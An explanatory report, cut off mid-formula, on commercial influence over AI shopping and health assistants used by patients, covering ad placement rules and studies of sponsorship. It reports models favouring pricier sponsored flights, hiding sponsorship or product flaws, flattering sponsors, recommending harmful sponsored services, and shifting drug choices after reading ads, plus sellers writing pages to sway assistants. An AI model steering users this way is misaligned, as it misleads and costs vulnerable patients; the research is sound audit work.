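# AI Shopping and Recommendation Assistants for Patients: Commercial Incentives, Loyalty and Audit

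## Patients, shopping assistants and the money behind the advice

AI assistants answer questions in conversation, and many now also recommend products and services. A shopping agent is an assistant that can also search shops, fill a basket, book or pay for the user. People who are ill, recovering or caring for someone ill use these systems, and the provider (the company that runs the assistant and decides how it earns money) may profit from what these users choose.

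A woman recovering from a mastectomy, the surgical removal of a breast, might ask an assistant for a bra and a breast form, the prosthesis that fills the empty cup. She knows her old size, where the scar is sore and roughly what she can spend, but she cannot judge how heavy the form should be, whether her skin will tolerate it while she heals, or whether one at three times the price would suit her better. The maker, the shop and the assistant's provider could each earn from the answer, and she has no way to tell which of them does.

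Her provider may have a conflict of interest, meaning that the best answer for the user is not the one that earns the provider the most. Having a conflict does not mean the provider has done anything wrong, since it can still point her to the cheaper form. The bad outcome is called steering, where a commercial interest rather than the user's needs changes what the assistant recommends or what the user picks.

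### How many people ask, and how many shop

Roughly a third of American adults now take health questions to an AI assistant. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons and 22% said they do so to learn about treatments. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health questions in the past year, and that 19% of all adults had used it to understand and compare treatment options. A West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults found a lower share, one in four, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). That survey ran in the last three months of 2025, which may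 explain part of the gap.

These users are disproportionately young and well-off, so they don't represent patients as a whole. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults under 30 were health users, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. The figures were 48% for upper-income adults and 28% for lower-income adults. The age gap may be narrowing, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the largest increases among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users.

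OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a much larger number, saying that more than 300 million people a week ask health-related questions. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The count is OpenAI's own and covers everything from lab results to building a healthier routine. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is based on 3.4 million conversations, which 65,689 American adults agreed to share over the year to June 2026. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, more than any of the other 27 subjects, and 49% of the participants had at least one conversation in which it was the main or a secondary subject. The participants were volunteers who already used ChatGPT, so the figures describe its users rather than American adults in general.

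The shopping figures come mostly from companies that sell services to retailers, and many are growth rates given without the starting numbers. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI tools rose 91% on Cyber Monday compared with a year earlier. Sugue's *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (2026) cites Adobe's finding that each of these visits brings in 83% more revenue than a visit from elsewhere. In September, EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cited a survey by the vendor Impact in which 69% of US consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping.

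*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that over half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150. For now, the assistant shapes the choice and a person still pays, so a seller who wants to influence the sale has to do it through the advice.

None of these numbers shows how many people do what the woman with the mastectomy does. Pew's eight reasons include treatments but not purchases, and web traffic data do not distinguish sick buyers from well ones. The closest figures come from a December 2025 survey by Rock Health, an investor in digital health, summarised in EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*. Among people who used chatbots for health, 59% had looked for treatment options for a diagnosis they already had, and 55% had checked prescription drugs and their side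 effects. Such questions are closely related to buying, but how often a purchase follows is unknown.

### Medical vulnerability

Medical vulnerability is a reduced ability to judge or resist an offer because of illness, treatment, recovery, fear, bereavement or caring for someone ill. It depends on the situation, so a woman who is easy to exploit in the week she leaves hospital may bargain hard two years later, and a surgeon can be vulnerable on the night her own child has a fever. Age or diagnosis is therefore a poor guide to who needs to be treated with care in a given conversation.

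Frightened patients also tend to be in a hurry. In a KFF survey of people who had used AI for health, 65% said a major reason was that they wanted quick or immediate information, and 28% said they had received test results before they could discuss them with a clinician. Someone alone with an alarming lab report wants relief from worry, so a product that promises relief has an advantage over advice to wait a few days.

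Comparing products is harder when a patient is tired. In the Rutgers University data, health's share of conversations is largest around 5 and 6 in the morning, at about one in eight. Some of those people have presumably been awake all night with pain or worry, while others just get up early, and the hourly totals don't distinguish between them.

People without clinical training depend on the expertise of others and often cannot check a health answer themselves. Liu's *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* describes this as a verification gap and reports that about 80 million Americans have limited health literacy. Users may also take a warm, empathetic tone as evidence of professional accountability or legal confidentiality. The main US health privacy law generally binds only certain organisations, such as hospitals and insurers, and their business partners, so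 it does not cover many conversations with consumer assistants.

Reported trust in AI health answers depends on how pollsters ask about it. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount for reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Gallup, which allowed a neutral answer, found that only 33% of recent users trusted it.

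An unnecessary purchase hurts patients more when they are short of money, and they may also have no clinician to advise against it. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% told KFF that being unable to afford a clinician was a major reason for asking AI. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a regular clinician or of an appointment. Gallup found that 14% of recent users, which it projects to about 14 million adults, had skipped a visit to a clinician because of what the AI told them. NORC found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care, who have the fewest other places to check its advice.

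A healthy carer can still be in a weak position. The husband who orders the bra for his wife cannot feel whether the band rubs, and he may find it hard to choose the cheaper item for someone he is afraid of losing. Carers are probably a large part of the audience. The Rutgers University researchers found that mothers ask about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers do.

"Patients" here includes cancer survivors. After treatment ends, a woman who has had a mastectomy has fewer appointments but will keep replacing her bras and breast forms for years. She may also worry about the cancer coming back, which can make a supplement or a private scan seem sensible. She would no longer call herself a patient, so a safeguard that applies only to people who are currently ill would not cover her.

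### Credence goods and the ordinary defences

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can find out how good they are. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a plain white T-shirt, by inspecting it before purchase. She can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only after trying it. With a credence good, she cannot judge well even after buying it whether she needed it or how good it was. Many medical treatments are credence goods, because a patient who recovers does not know whether she would have recovered anyway, and one who gets worse does not know whether a different treatment would have helped.

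The woman's shopping list spans these categories. The bra is mostly an experience good, since she will know within a week if it chafes. The breast form is harder to judge because she can feel whether it is comfortable, but she has never worn the others and cannot tell whether it was worth the extra money. If the assistant adds a compression sleeve to prevent swelling in her arm and the arm never swells, she cannot tell whether the sleeve worked or she never needed it. A seller of credence goods can therefore recommend too much for a long time without the customer noticing.

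Someone buying a kettle can guard against a bad recommendation by waiting for a sale, trying another shop, remembering which brand broke last time, asking a friend who owns one, or returning it. Most of these protections fail a woman at home after a mastectomy with a surgical drain in her side. She has never bought a breast form before, and most of her friends don't own one. Waiting means going out with one side of her shirt flat, and posting a parcel back is a chore when she cannot lift her arm.

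*AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most consumers verify an assistant's suggestions before they buy, especially for costly or health-related purchases. This protects them if they have an independent source to check. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about physical health later followed up with a clinician, as did 42% of those who had asked about mental health. However, clinicians are more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis than an inflated price for a product such as a prosthesis.

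### Five routes from money to the answer

Money can reach the woman's answer in five ways.

| Route | What happens in her case | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| An ad beside the answer | A labelled advertisement for a lingerie brand appears below the reply. | The brand pays the provider for views or clicks. |
| A sponsored recommendation inside the answer | The reply itself names a breast form because its maker paid for the mention. | The maker pays the provider for the mention. |
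| A commission on a purchase | The reply favours a shop that pays the provider when she buys. | The provider earns only if a sale follows. |
| Referral to the provider's own services | The reply sends her to a clinic, pharmacy or shop that the provider owns. | The provider's own business gets the custom. |
| Promotional text from a tool or web page | The model reads a product page that a seller wrote to win recommendations, and repeats its claims. | The seller gets the sale, and the provider may earn nothing. |

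Upselling, which means steering a user to a more expensive product than they need or to an additional one, can happen through any of these routes, as can emotional pressure.

Ads beside the answer are the most established route for commercial influence. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the official documentation of the main assistants as of May 2026 and found paid advertising in ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Meta says it may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise advertising across its platforms, so a question about breast forms could in principle shape the ads someone sees on Instagram. OpenAI says it does not use connected medical records to target ads. Anthropic has said that Claude will stay free of ads and unsolicited third-party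 product placements, and Perplexity says advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products.

Computer scientists have published several designs for auctioning space within an AI assistant's generated text, but Qiu and Mei found no working system that openly does this. A sponsor could pay to influence an answer without having its product named, which would leave nothing obvious to label as advertising. In one of Qiu and Mei's hypothetical examples, a user asks about tiredness and the assistant talks about vitamin deficiency instead of lifestyle changes because supplement makers have paid for that emphasis.

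A commission creates a sharper conflict of interest than an ad does. If an advertiser pays by the view, the provider earns money whatever the woman does next, but it earns a commission only if she buys. If she should buy nothing until the wound has healed, the provider earns no commission by telling her so. The checkout features that Qiu and Mei list for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity are a natural place to collect commissions, but a checkout button alone does not prove that a provider takes them or lets them affect the ranking.

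Referral is harder to condemn outright, because the patient may need a clinician. Athni's *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* describes how Amazon's health assistant can lead users to the company's own One Medical clinics and its pharmacy. The conflict of interest arises when the assistant leaves out alternatives, such as a cheaper rival pharmacy or a free hospital fitting service.

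The fifth route is for sellers to write their web pages to suit AI assistants. This needs no deal with the provider, so even a provider that sells no advertising is exposed to it. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which adding citations, quotations and statistics to a web page raised its visibility in generated answers by up to roughly 40%. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that shopping agents are less susceptible to ads aimed at people, which gives sellers a growing reason to try this.

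The remedy depends on who is behind the influence. Qiu and Mei match paid advertising with disclosure, a platform's favouring of its own products with antitrust enforcement, and manipulation by outsiders with platform security. For measurement they use a single definition throughout. Commercial influence on a product x, for a user u in a context c, is the difference

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

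where π is the commercial intervention and ∅ means no intervention. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends x, or that the user selects it, with the money in play. The second is the same probability without it. If the woman's assistant would name the expensive breast form in 60% of replies under a sponsorship deal and in 20% without one, the influence is 40 percentage points. She gets one reply, from one side of that subtraction, and cannot work out the difference from it.

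## How ads are kept out of health conversations

An AI provider that sells ads can protect sick users by showing them none while they discuss their illness. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all promised some version of this. The promise is simpler than one about the wording of answers, because an ad is either shown or not, but keeping it depends on software recognising which conversations are sensitive. This section focuses mainly on ChatGPT because OpenAI publishes detailed rules and has revised them seven times since March.

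OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that by 31 August its ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The ads appear on the Free plan and the low-priced Go plan, but not on the more expensive plans.

### From the advertiser to the screen

Suppose a company wants to advertise compression sleeves for women recovering from breast surgery. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies*, in the version dated 20 November 2026, the company itself comes under review first. OpenAI assesses whether it is a legitimate business, looks for signs of fraud and may ask for proof of a licence. Health advertisers face a further hurdle, since OpenAI generally admits them only in the United States, case by case, and only in these categories:

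- hospitals and urgent care
- medical tests and diagnostic products
- dietary supplements
- consumer medical devices, wearables and apps
- dental services
- vision services and products
- health insurance
- minimally invasive cosmetic procedures
- disease awareness campaigns that do not argue for a policy

The sleeve would probably count as a consumer medical device. OpenAI then reviews the ad's title, text and images and the web page it links to. Automated systems, including language models, do most of the reviewing and pass some cases to people. The review is supposed to exclude unsupported treatment claims, experimental therapies and health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". Companies selling breast forms will have to word their ads carefully, because body image is much of the reason people buy them.

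Advertisers on ChatGPT target their approved ads by writing "context hints", which are plain-language descriptions of the conversations they want, rather than by buying exact search terms (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). The ad system weighs these hints together with the current chat, the ad's content and the advertiser's bid. OpenAI does not list the hints among the materials it reviews before approval, although a hint such as "women worried about swelling after surgery" would reveal more about the advertiser's aim than the ad does.

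OpenAI's last check covers the conversation's subject, whether that subject is central, and whether someone has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. The policy bars ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. It also bars them where a user shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and where a real person is vulnerable through grief, loneliness or a serious health condition. That last rule would cover someone asking about a neighbour's cancer. A labelled ad can appear below the reply only if the conversation passes.

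Under the policy, a conversation that mentions a subject only in passing may also still be eligible for ads, but presenting the subject as educational or fictional does not automatically make the conversation eligible.

OpenAI expects some mistakes. Users can report an ad, and the company may pause it while it investigates. Reporting works better for fraudulent ads than for legitimate ads shown in the wrong conversation, because a user will report a misplaced ad only if they know the placement rule and are well enough to report it.

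### How the rule changed

OpenAI first announced on 16 January 2026 that ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). Senator Edward Markey's letter to the company that month listed health among those topics, and OpenAI's launch post of 9 February, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), also named health. In the post, OpenAI said it would "expand responsibly", though AdExchanger noted that the company did not outline what responsible advertising on such subjects might look like.

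The broad exclusion lasted about three months. OpenAI published its first full ad policy in March, and in April it stopped blocking ads by default where users sought medical, legal or financial advice. Ads could now appear with a general question about how statins work, but OpenAI still barred them from sensitive conversations, such as a user's account of his own heart attack.

There is a reasonable case for the April change, since a ban on all medical topics also removes ads from questions about toothbrushes and reading glasses, and ads help pay for free access. But software can identify a topic much more easily than a personal situation, and outsiders can test a topic ban with a list of questions.

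In May OpenAI added an explanation of how it reviews ads, and in July it set out which health categories and markets were eligible. Some advertisers heard about the July change before the public did. On 16 July, *AI Advertising is Coming to Healthcare* (Horst, 2026), a blog post from the health data and consulting company IQVIA, relayed an advertising partner's guidance that hospitals, insurers and device makers might now qualify, though OpenAI's published policy did not yet reflect this. The August and September revisions dealt with legal services, housing, jobs and OpenAI's right to refuse ads. The November revision added detail on ad placement, which OpenAI describes as a clarification of existing policy.

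OpenAI did not correct the launch post to match. In August, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported that the post still had the original sentence about sensitive or regulated topics. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, OpenAI promises no ads near "personal health". The November policy bars them from conversations about "a sensitive health condition", which may be narrower still. A sprained ankle is certainly a health matter and presumably a personal health matter, but it may not be a "sensitive health condition", a term OpenAI does not define.

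The policy's wording was already vague in the spring. Writing for the NAI, an advertising industry body, Snyder objected in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* to loosely defined terms such as "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys". The November examples partly address that objection. Snyder also asked whether the exclusions would hold under commercial pressure, and the April change suggests that they can loosen quickly.

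### Hospitals as advertisers

By late November, hospitals could hire a specialist to advertise on ChatGPT. Pennic (2026), in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, describes a service that WebMD Ignite, a healthcare marketing business, developed with OpenAI for eligible US health systems. The service already has live campaigns, including one for the cardiology service of an academic medical centre. It includes testing different messages, targeting ads by area and testing which eligible conversations suit them. OpenAI decides which advertisers and ads to accept and where the ads run. Advertisers do not see the chats.

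People with heart trouble are the most valuable audience for a cardiology department's ads, but the placement rule is meant to keep the ads out of conversations where they mention their condition. The ads can still appear when people compare local hospitals, ask what a cardiologist does, or ask the price of a heart scan without giving a reason. Some of these people will be patients, so the campaign can reach sick people without breaking any rule. Such an ad may be useful to someone looking for a hospital, but it promotes whichever hospital paid for it.

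### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google has moved in the same direction as OpenAI. In March 2026, it still blocked ads inside its AI-generated summaries for health queries, according to PPC Land. *About ads and AI Overviews*, Google's help page for advertisers, lists that exclusion but allows ads in general to run above or below a summary. By mid-2026, Google's ads liaison had confirmed a small US test of healthcare ads in AI Mode, the company's conversational search, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The first round excluded ads that carry text disclaimers.

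In October Google extended its US ad tests in AI Mode and AI Overviews to pharmaceutical products, including prescription drugs. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*, looked for these ads and found none, so the test may be small. Google now goes further than OpenAI, whose listed categories do not include prescription drugs. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that later that month Google announced AI Mode ads for more countries and, in the US, for conversations of several turns. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said in January it had no current plans for ads in the separate Gemini app.

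Outside the UK, the EU and South Korea, Meta uses conversations with its AI to target ads, but says it excludes those about health and other sensitive topics. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how Meta will separate those topics from the rest. Meta's promise covers only the use of data, so a woman who discusses her mastectomy with its AI may still see a bra advertisement on Instagram that evening for other reasons. She has no easy way to check whether the conversation caused it.

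Microsoft runs ads in Copilot, but it is unclear whether it keeps them out of health conversations. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) names Copilot and ChatGPT as services whose advertising creates a reason to track users. It examined web tracking on 20 chatbots, using the prompt "pregnancy test near me" because it combines health with location. Trackers can run on the same page as the prompt, the reply and a title generated from them, so a chat without ads may still leak health information to advertising companies. Health-privacy and consumer law limit what those companies may do with that information.

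### The threshold for showing an ad

Software cannot be certain that a conversation is sensitive. At best it can estimate a probability, p, and the provider then has to decide how high p may be before it withholds the ad. Let R be the value of showing an ad in a harmless chat and H the harm of showing one in a sensitive chat. If withholding the ad counts as zero, showing it is worth (1 − p)R − pH on average. The ad should appear when that is positive, which means when

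p < R/(R + H).

OpenAI does not describe its system in these terms, but any provider that turns a probability into a yes or no uses a cut-off, and that cut-off implies a judgment about how harmful a misplaced ad is. A provider that shows ads whenever the probability that a chat is sensitive is below 10% acts as though an ad in a sensitive chat does nine times as much harm as an ad in a harmless chat does good.

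The outcome depends heavily on who sets H. In the table, R is two cents and the software estimates a 3% probability that a chat is sensitive. All the figures are illustrative.

| Who sets H | H | Cut-off | Result at p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sales team that counts only a wasted ad | $0.02 | 50% | Ad appears |
| A provider that counts lost goodwill | $0.18 | 10% | Ad appears |
| A patient who counts distress and a bad purchase | $20 | 0.1% | No ad |

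The provider has little reason to use the patient's figure, because most of that $20 is her loss. It notices the harm if she complains, hides the ad or cancels her account. In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. These results are encouraging for the average user, but harm to a small group of frightened people would barely change the results.

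Small error rates matter at this scale. Suppose ad-supported users have 100 million sensitive conversations a week and the software misses 2% of them, or two million. If a quarter of those show an ad, 500,000 ads a week appear where the policy forbids them.

A stricter cut-off would catch more of these, but it would also withhold ads from harmless chats. Suppose it halves the misses but blocks 10 million more harmless chats a week, a quarter of which would have carried an ad. The provider loses 2.5 million ads worth two cents each, or $50,000, and 250,000 ads disappear from sensitive chats. If each of those ads does 18 cents of harm, removing them is worth $45,000, which is less than the lost revenue, so the provider keeps the looser setting. But at the patient's figure of $20 each, removing them is worth $5 million, which makes the looser setting very hard to defend.

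### Pyjamas, supplements and sore feet

OpenAI's placement rule refers to the content and context of a conversation, but OpenAI does not spell out whether a health disclosure in one chat should block ads in a later chat that isn't about illness. For example, a woman might tell ChatGPT on Monday that she has breast cancer, then open a new chat on Tuesday and ask for comfortable pyjamas.

Memory makes it harder to keep ads separate from health conversations. If a patient has ad personalisation and memory switched on, OpenAI may use saved memories and recent chats to select an ad. OpenAI says that advertisers never receive sensitive information such as health details, but this commitment does not by itself prevent those details from affecting the selection. Her illness could also affect the selection through ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT might remember her operation and suggest pyjamas that button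 at the front, and OpenAI lists personalised replies among the signals it can use for ads. The software could then classify the conversation as sensitive and withhold the ad, or it could show an ad for post-surgery nightwear.

A patient can turn personalisation off so that ads depend on the current chat. This keeps Monday's health conversation from shaping Tuesday's ads, but a placement check that also ignored that conversation would have no basis for protecting her. The assistant would do better to use its memory only to protect her, though someone would have to decide how long to keep that memory. A week is too short for cancer, but a woman ten years past treatment may not want a shop to treat her as a patient.

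OpenAI offers cruder options that avoid the problem. Temporary Chats carry no ads, and Free users who cannot afford a paid plan can remove ads altogether if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools.

When people ask general questions about supplements, those who keep an illness private, often for good reasons, get less protection from ads than those who reveal it. Someone who asks whether magnesium helps with sleep has disclosed no condition, and an ad shown to her would probably comply with every rule. Medical advice no longer blocks ads by default, approved supplement makers can advertise in the US, and OpenAI's separate rule on wellness claims may permit ads for supplements that major retailers widely sell, as long as the ad makes no medical claim. But she may be awake at night during chemotherapy, and she may never be able to tell whether a supplement helps. If she had mentioned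 the chemotherapy, the rule should have protected her.

Other shopping questions mention a condition openly. A test of ChatGPT ads by the marketing agency Floodlight, described in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, used 50 prompts in each of 11 product categories. In one prompt, the user has had plantar fasciitis, a painful heel condition, for six months and asks which trainers would give the arch support a podiatrist recommended. The condition is the reason for the purchase, not a passing reference, but many people would not call it sensitive and might welcome an ad for suitable shoes. If the user had a diabetic foot ulcer instead, the question would still be about shoes, but an ad would be much harder to justify. A good classifier therefore has to distinguish between the two conditions as well as detect that a condition is mentioned.

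### What anyone has measured

Deda reports that SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking tools, ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in the US on 23 July 2026 and found ads on 28.69% of those about healthcare. Each category had about 2,500 prompts, so roughly 700 healthcare prompts showed an ad. The rate in Google's AI Mode was 2.64%.

These ads do not show that OpenAI broke its rules. Search Engine Journal pointed out that SE Ranking did not publish the prompts, and a commercial healthcare question may not disclose anyone's illness. The comparison with Google is also imprecise, because SE Ranking collected the two datasets 23 days apart and chose the search terms to trigger Google ads. The figure does show that by July ads often appeared with health-related shopping questions, which a reader of the February launch post would not have expected.

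SE Ranking also measured how well ads matched the questions. In healthcare, 5% of ads were no closer to the question than an ad picked at random, compared with 14.35% across all categories. So the system seems fairly good at recognising a health topic when it has an ad to show. The study did not test whether it can recognise that a particular person is ill.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports on an audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues, who created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. Accounts that represented lower-income users were more likely to receive ads. The odds of receiving one fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income, or about 18% for an additional $10,000. The researchers could not explain the pattern. If it also holds for ads that appear in health conversations by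 mistake, lower-income users would see those ads more often, and they have less money to lose on a bad purchase.

Neither study compared conversations in which users disclose an illness with similar ones in which they do not. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often ads reach personal health conversations, on ChatGPT or any other assistant. OpenAI's policy gives no error rate, so the true figure could be much lower or much higher than the 2% in the example above.

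## How sponsorship changes what a model recommends

Sponsorship can change what a model recommends, either because the provider instructs the model to favour a seller or because the model reads promotional text. An ad placed below a reply does not change the reply.

Both instructions and product descriptions can change what a language model recommends, because the model writes its reply from one long text, called its context, that can contain both. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the provider writes and the user does not see. The user's messages follow, often along with fetched web pages. A shop's system prompt might tell the model to favour breast forms from three partner brands. A fetched page might only describe one brand's form as the softest on the market, but that description can still affect the answer. *Advertising in AI systems*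 (2025) uses the term "generative advertisement" for a reply that a model produces from both the user's question and sponsored information.

### A drug ad before a clinical case

The strongest health evidence concerns promotional text without an instruction. In November 2026, Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a study of drug ads in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that they gave 33 physician-written cases to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In this paired test, the models saw each case either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug ad, while the patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same. The researchers analysed 258,559 responses.

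In the main experiment in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), the model had to choose one of four drugs for a patient. The ad described its product but did not ask the model to recommend it. Models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the ad and 35% without it. The difference was 12.7 points before rounding, or about one extra recommendation in every eight responses.

The effect varied widely by provider. Jeannot reports shifts of more than 20 points for the three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, but no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models in the study (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6). An ad in the context therefore doesn't always sway a model, though the study does not establish why the Claude models differed. In four combinations of model and case, two of them involving dapagliflozin for heart failure, the ad took the drug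 from 0% of answers to 100%.

The ads did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. Perhaps the models had strong reasons to reject a bad option but little reason to choose one good option over another, so a short ad could change which one they recommended. This result is more reassuring for a patient whose case has an obviously wrong answer than for someone choosing between breast forms, where many products are acceptable and no clinical guideline ranks them.

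In a subset of cases, the models explained their choices in free text. Only 29.9% of these answers mentioned the ad, a share that ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers. Some of that gap would exist even if the ad had no influence, because an answer that recommends a drug usually lists its benefits, as the ad does.

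Whether a model mentions the ad is also a poor guide to whether the ad influenced it. Opus 4.6 mentioned the ad most often, but the ad had no clear effect on its choices. The models' stated confidence did not change when an ad was present, so a reader could not use it as a warning either.

The study used simulated conversations, each with one question, and the researchers placed one ad directly in that question. A real conversation may run for an hour and include pages from several competing sellers, which could weaken or compound the effect. The researchers did not test specialised medical tools or examine whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, costs or anyone's health.

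### Why a shift between acceptable drugs is hard to see

Evaluations of medical AI often check whether an answer agrees with clinical guidance. An answer still passes if an ad changes the recommended drug from one suitable option to another. For example, dapagliflozin is an established treatment for heart failure, so a cardiologist who read a single answer recommending it would have no reason to object.

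A tester can detect the influence only by comparing many answers. They would need roughly 240 answers with the ad and 240 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 47.6% at the usual 5% significance level.

Such a shift can still be expensive. Suppose two drugs work equally well, but one costs $20 a month and the other $220. If 1,000 patients follow the assistant's advice and an ad moves 12.7% of them to the more expensive drug, the total bill rises by $25,400 a month. The patients' average health might not change, so a hospital that tracked only health outcomes would miss the increase.

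A patient's preferences should also count most when the choice is between acceptable drugs. One patient may hate injections, while another would prefer a weekly injection to a daily tablet. An ad can displace those preferences without making the answer medically wrong. Ads are also unlikely to favour a cheap generic that several companies sell, because a company that paid to advertise it would share the extra sales with its rivals.

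Models can favor particular products even when their answers contain no ads. JST's *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a press release from Japan's science and technology agency, describes a *Nature Health* study of about 880,000 drug recommendations from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Where several products existed for the same disease and active ingredient, a single product was the first choice in 97.5% of cases on average. The models tended to prefer original brands to generics, and following their advice could raise drug spending considerably.

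*When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) links these preferences to brand recognition and online visibility, and adds that the choices often differed from real prescribing. Years of marketing may therefore shape an answer before anyone buys an ad, though a link with visibility does not prove that marketing was the cause. An ad for a cheaper generic could even improve such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in both studies, so a model whose recommendations barely change in response to ads may still favor expensive drugs.

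*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare experiment in which decisions moved in the direction of the AI's advice. The chatbot almost always added cautions when it discussed medication, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Spending on medication fell and spending on tests rose modestly, leaving the total unchanged. This bias came from the model's built-in caution rather than from a sponsor, but a sponsor would pay for the same shift in spending from one product to another.

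### An instruction to favour a seller

The most detailed tests of a provider's instruction used flights, not medicines. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. They identified seven situations in which the company gains if the assistant stops cooperating with the user. They derived these from US advertising rules and the linguist Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers are truthful, informative, relevant and clear.

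The first five rows below come from the flight experiments. The last two come from tests with study help and loans.

| Conflict | Reply that favours the company | How often models gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Two products are equal, but the sponsored one costs more. | Recommends the dearer one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to buy from a seller that is not a sponsor. | Brings up a sponsored rival | Every model at least sometimes, Grok 4.1 Fast always |
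| The user will buy either a sponsored or an unsponsored product. | Lies about the products or flatters the sponsored one | No false facts found; flattery ranged from almost never (Claude Opus 4.5) to about 95% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| The user might hesitate on learning of the sponsorship. | Leaves the sponsorship out | 65% on average |
| The sponsored product has a flaw, in this test its price. | Leaves the flaw out | 21% on average |
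| The model can do the task itself. | Promotes a sponsored service | 0% for GPT-5.1, 39% for Gemini 3 Pro, 47% for Grok 4.1 Fast |
| A sponsored service would probably harm the user. | Recommends it anyway | At least 60% for every model shown except Claude Opus 4.5 (0–1%) |

The rates for flattery and omissions cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. In the study-help test, every model solved the maths problem, so the fault was unnecessary promotion, not refusal to help.

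In the main flight experiment, the model acts as a booking site's assistant for a customer who wants to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The system prompt asks the model to prioritize three sponsoring airlines, which the researchers picked at random for each trial. The model then has to suggest one of two comparable flights, and the sponsored one costs about twice as much as the other.

Grok 4.1 Fast suggested the more expensive flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. The instruction was deliberately mild, so a model could suggest the cheaper flight without disobeying. Two other wordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

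Richer customers fared worse, as models suggested the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers with prestigious jobs, such as neurosurgeons, and to 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. The gap was around 60 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro but two for Claude Opus 4.5. When models reasoned step by step before answering, the rate for richer customers rose by 17.5 points. The rate for poorer customers fell by nine points, which was within the margin of error.

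However, the prompts differed in more than the customer's wealth. The richer customers were flying to concerts, holidays and a professional retreat, while the poorer ones had a relative without a carer or an urgent problem with a landlord. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the customer's reason for travelling.

A follow-up test isolated money by stating the customer's wealth and the site's commission. Wu and colleagues modelled the probability of a sponsored recommendation as

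P = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

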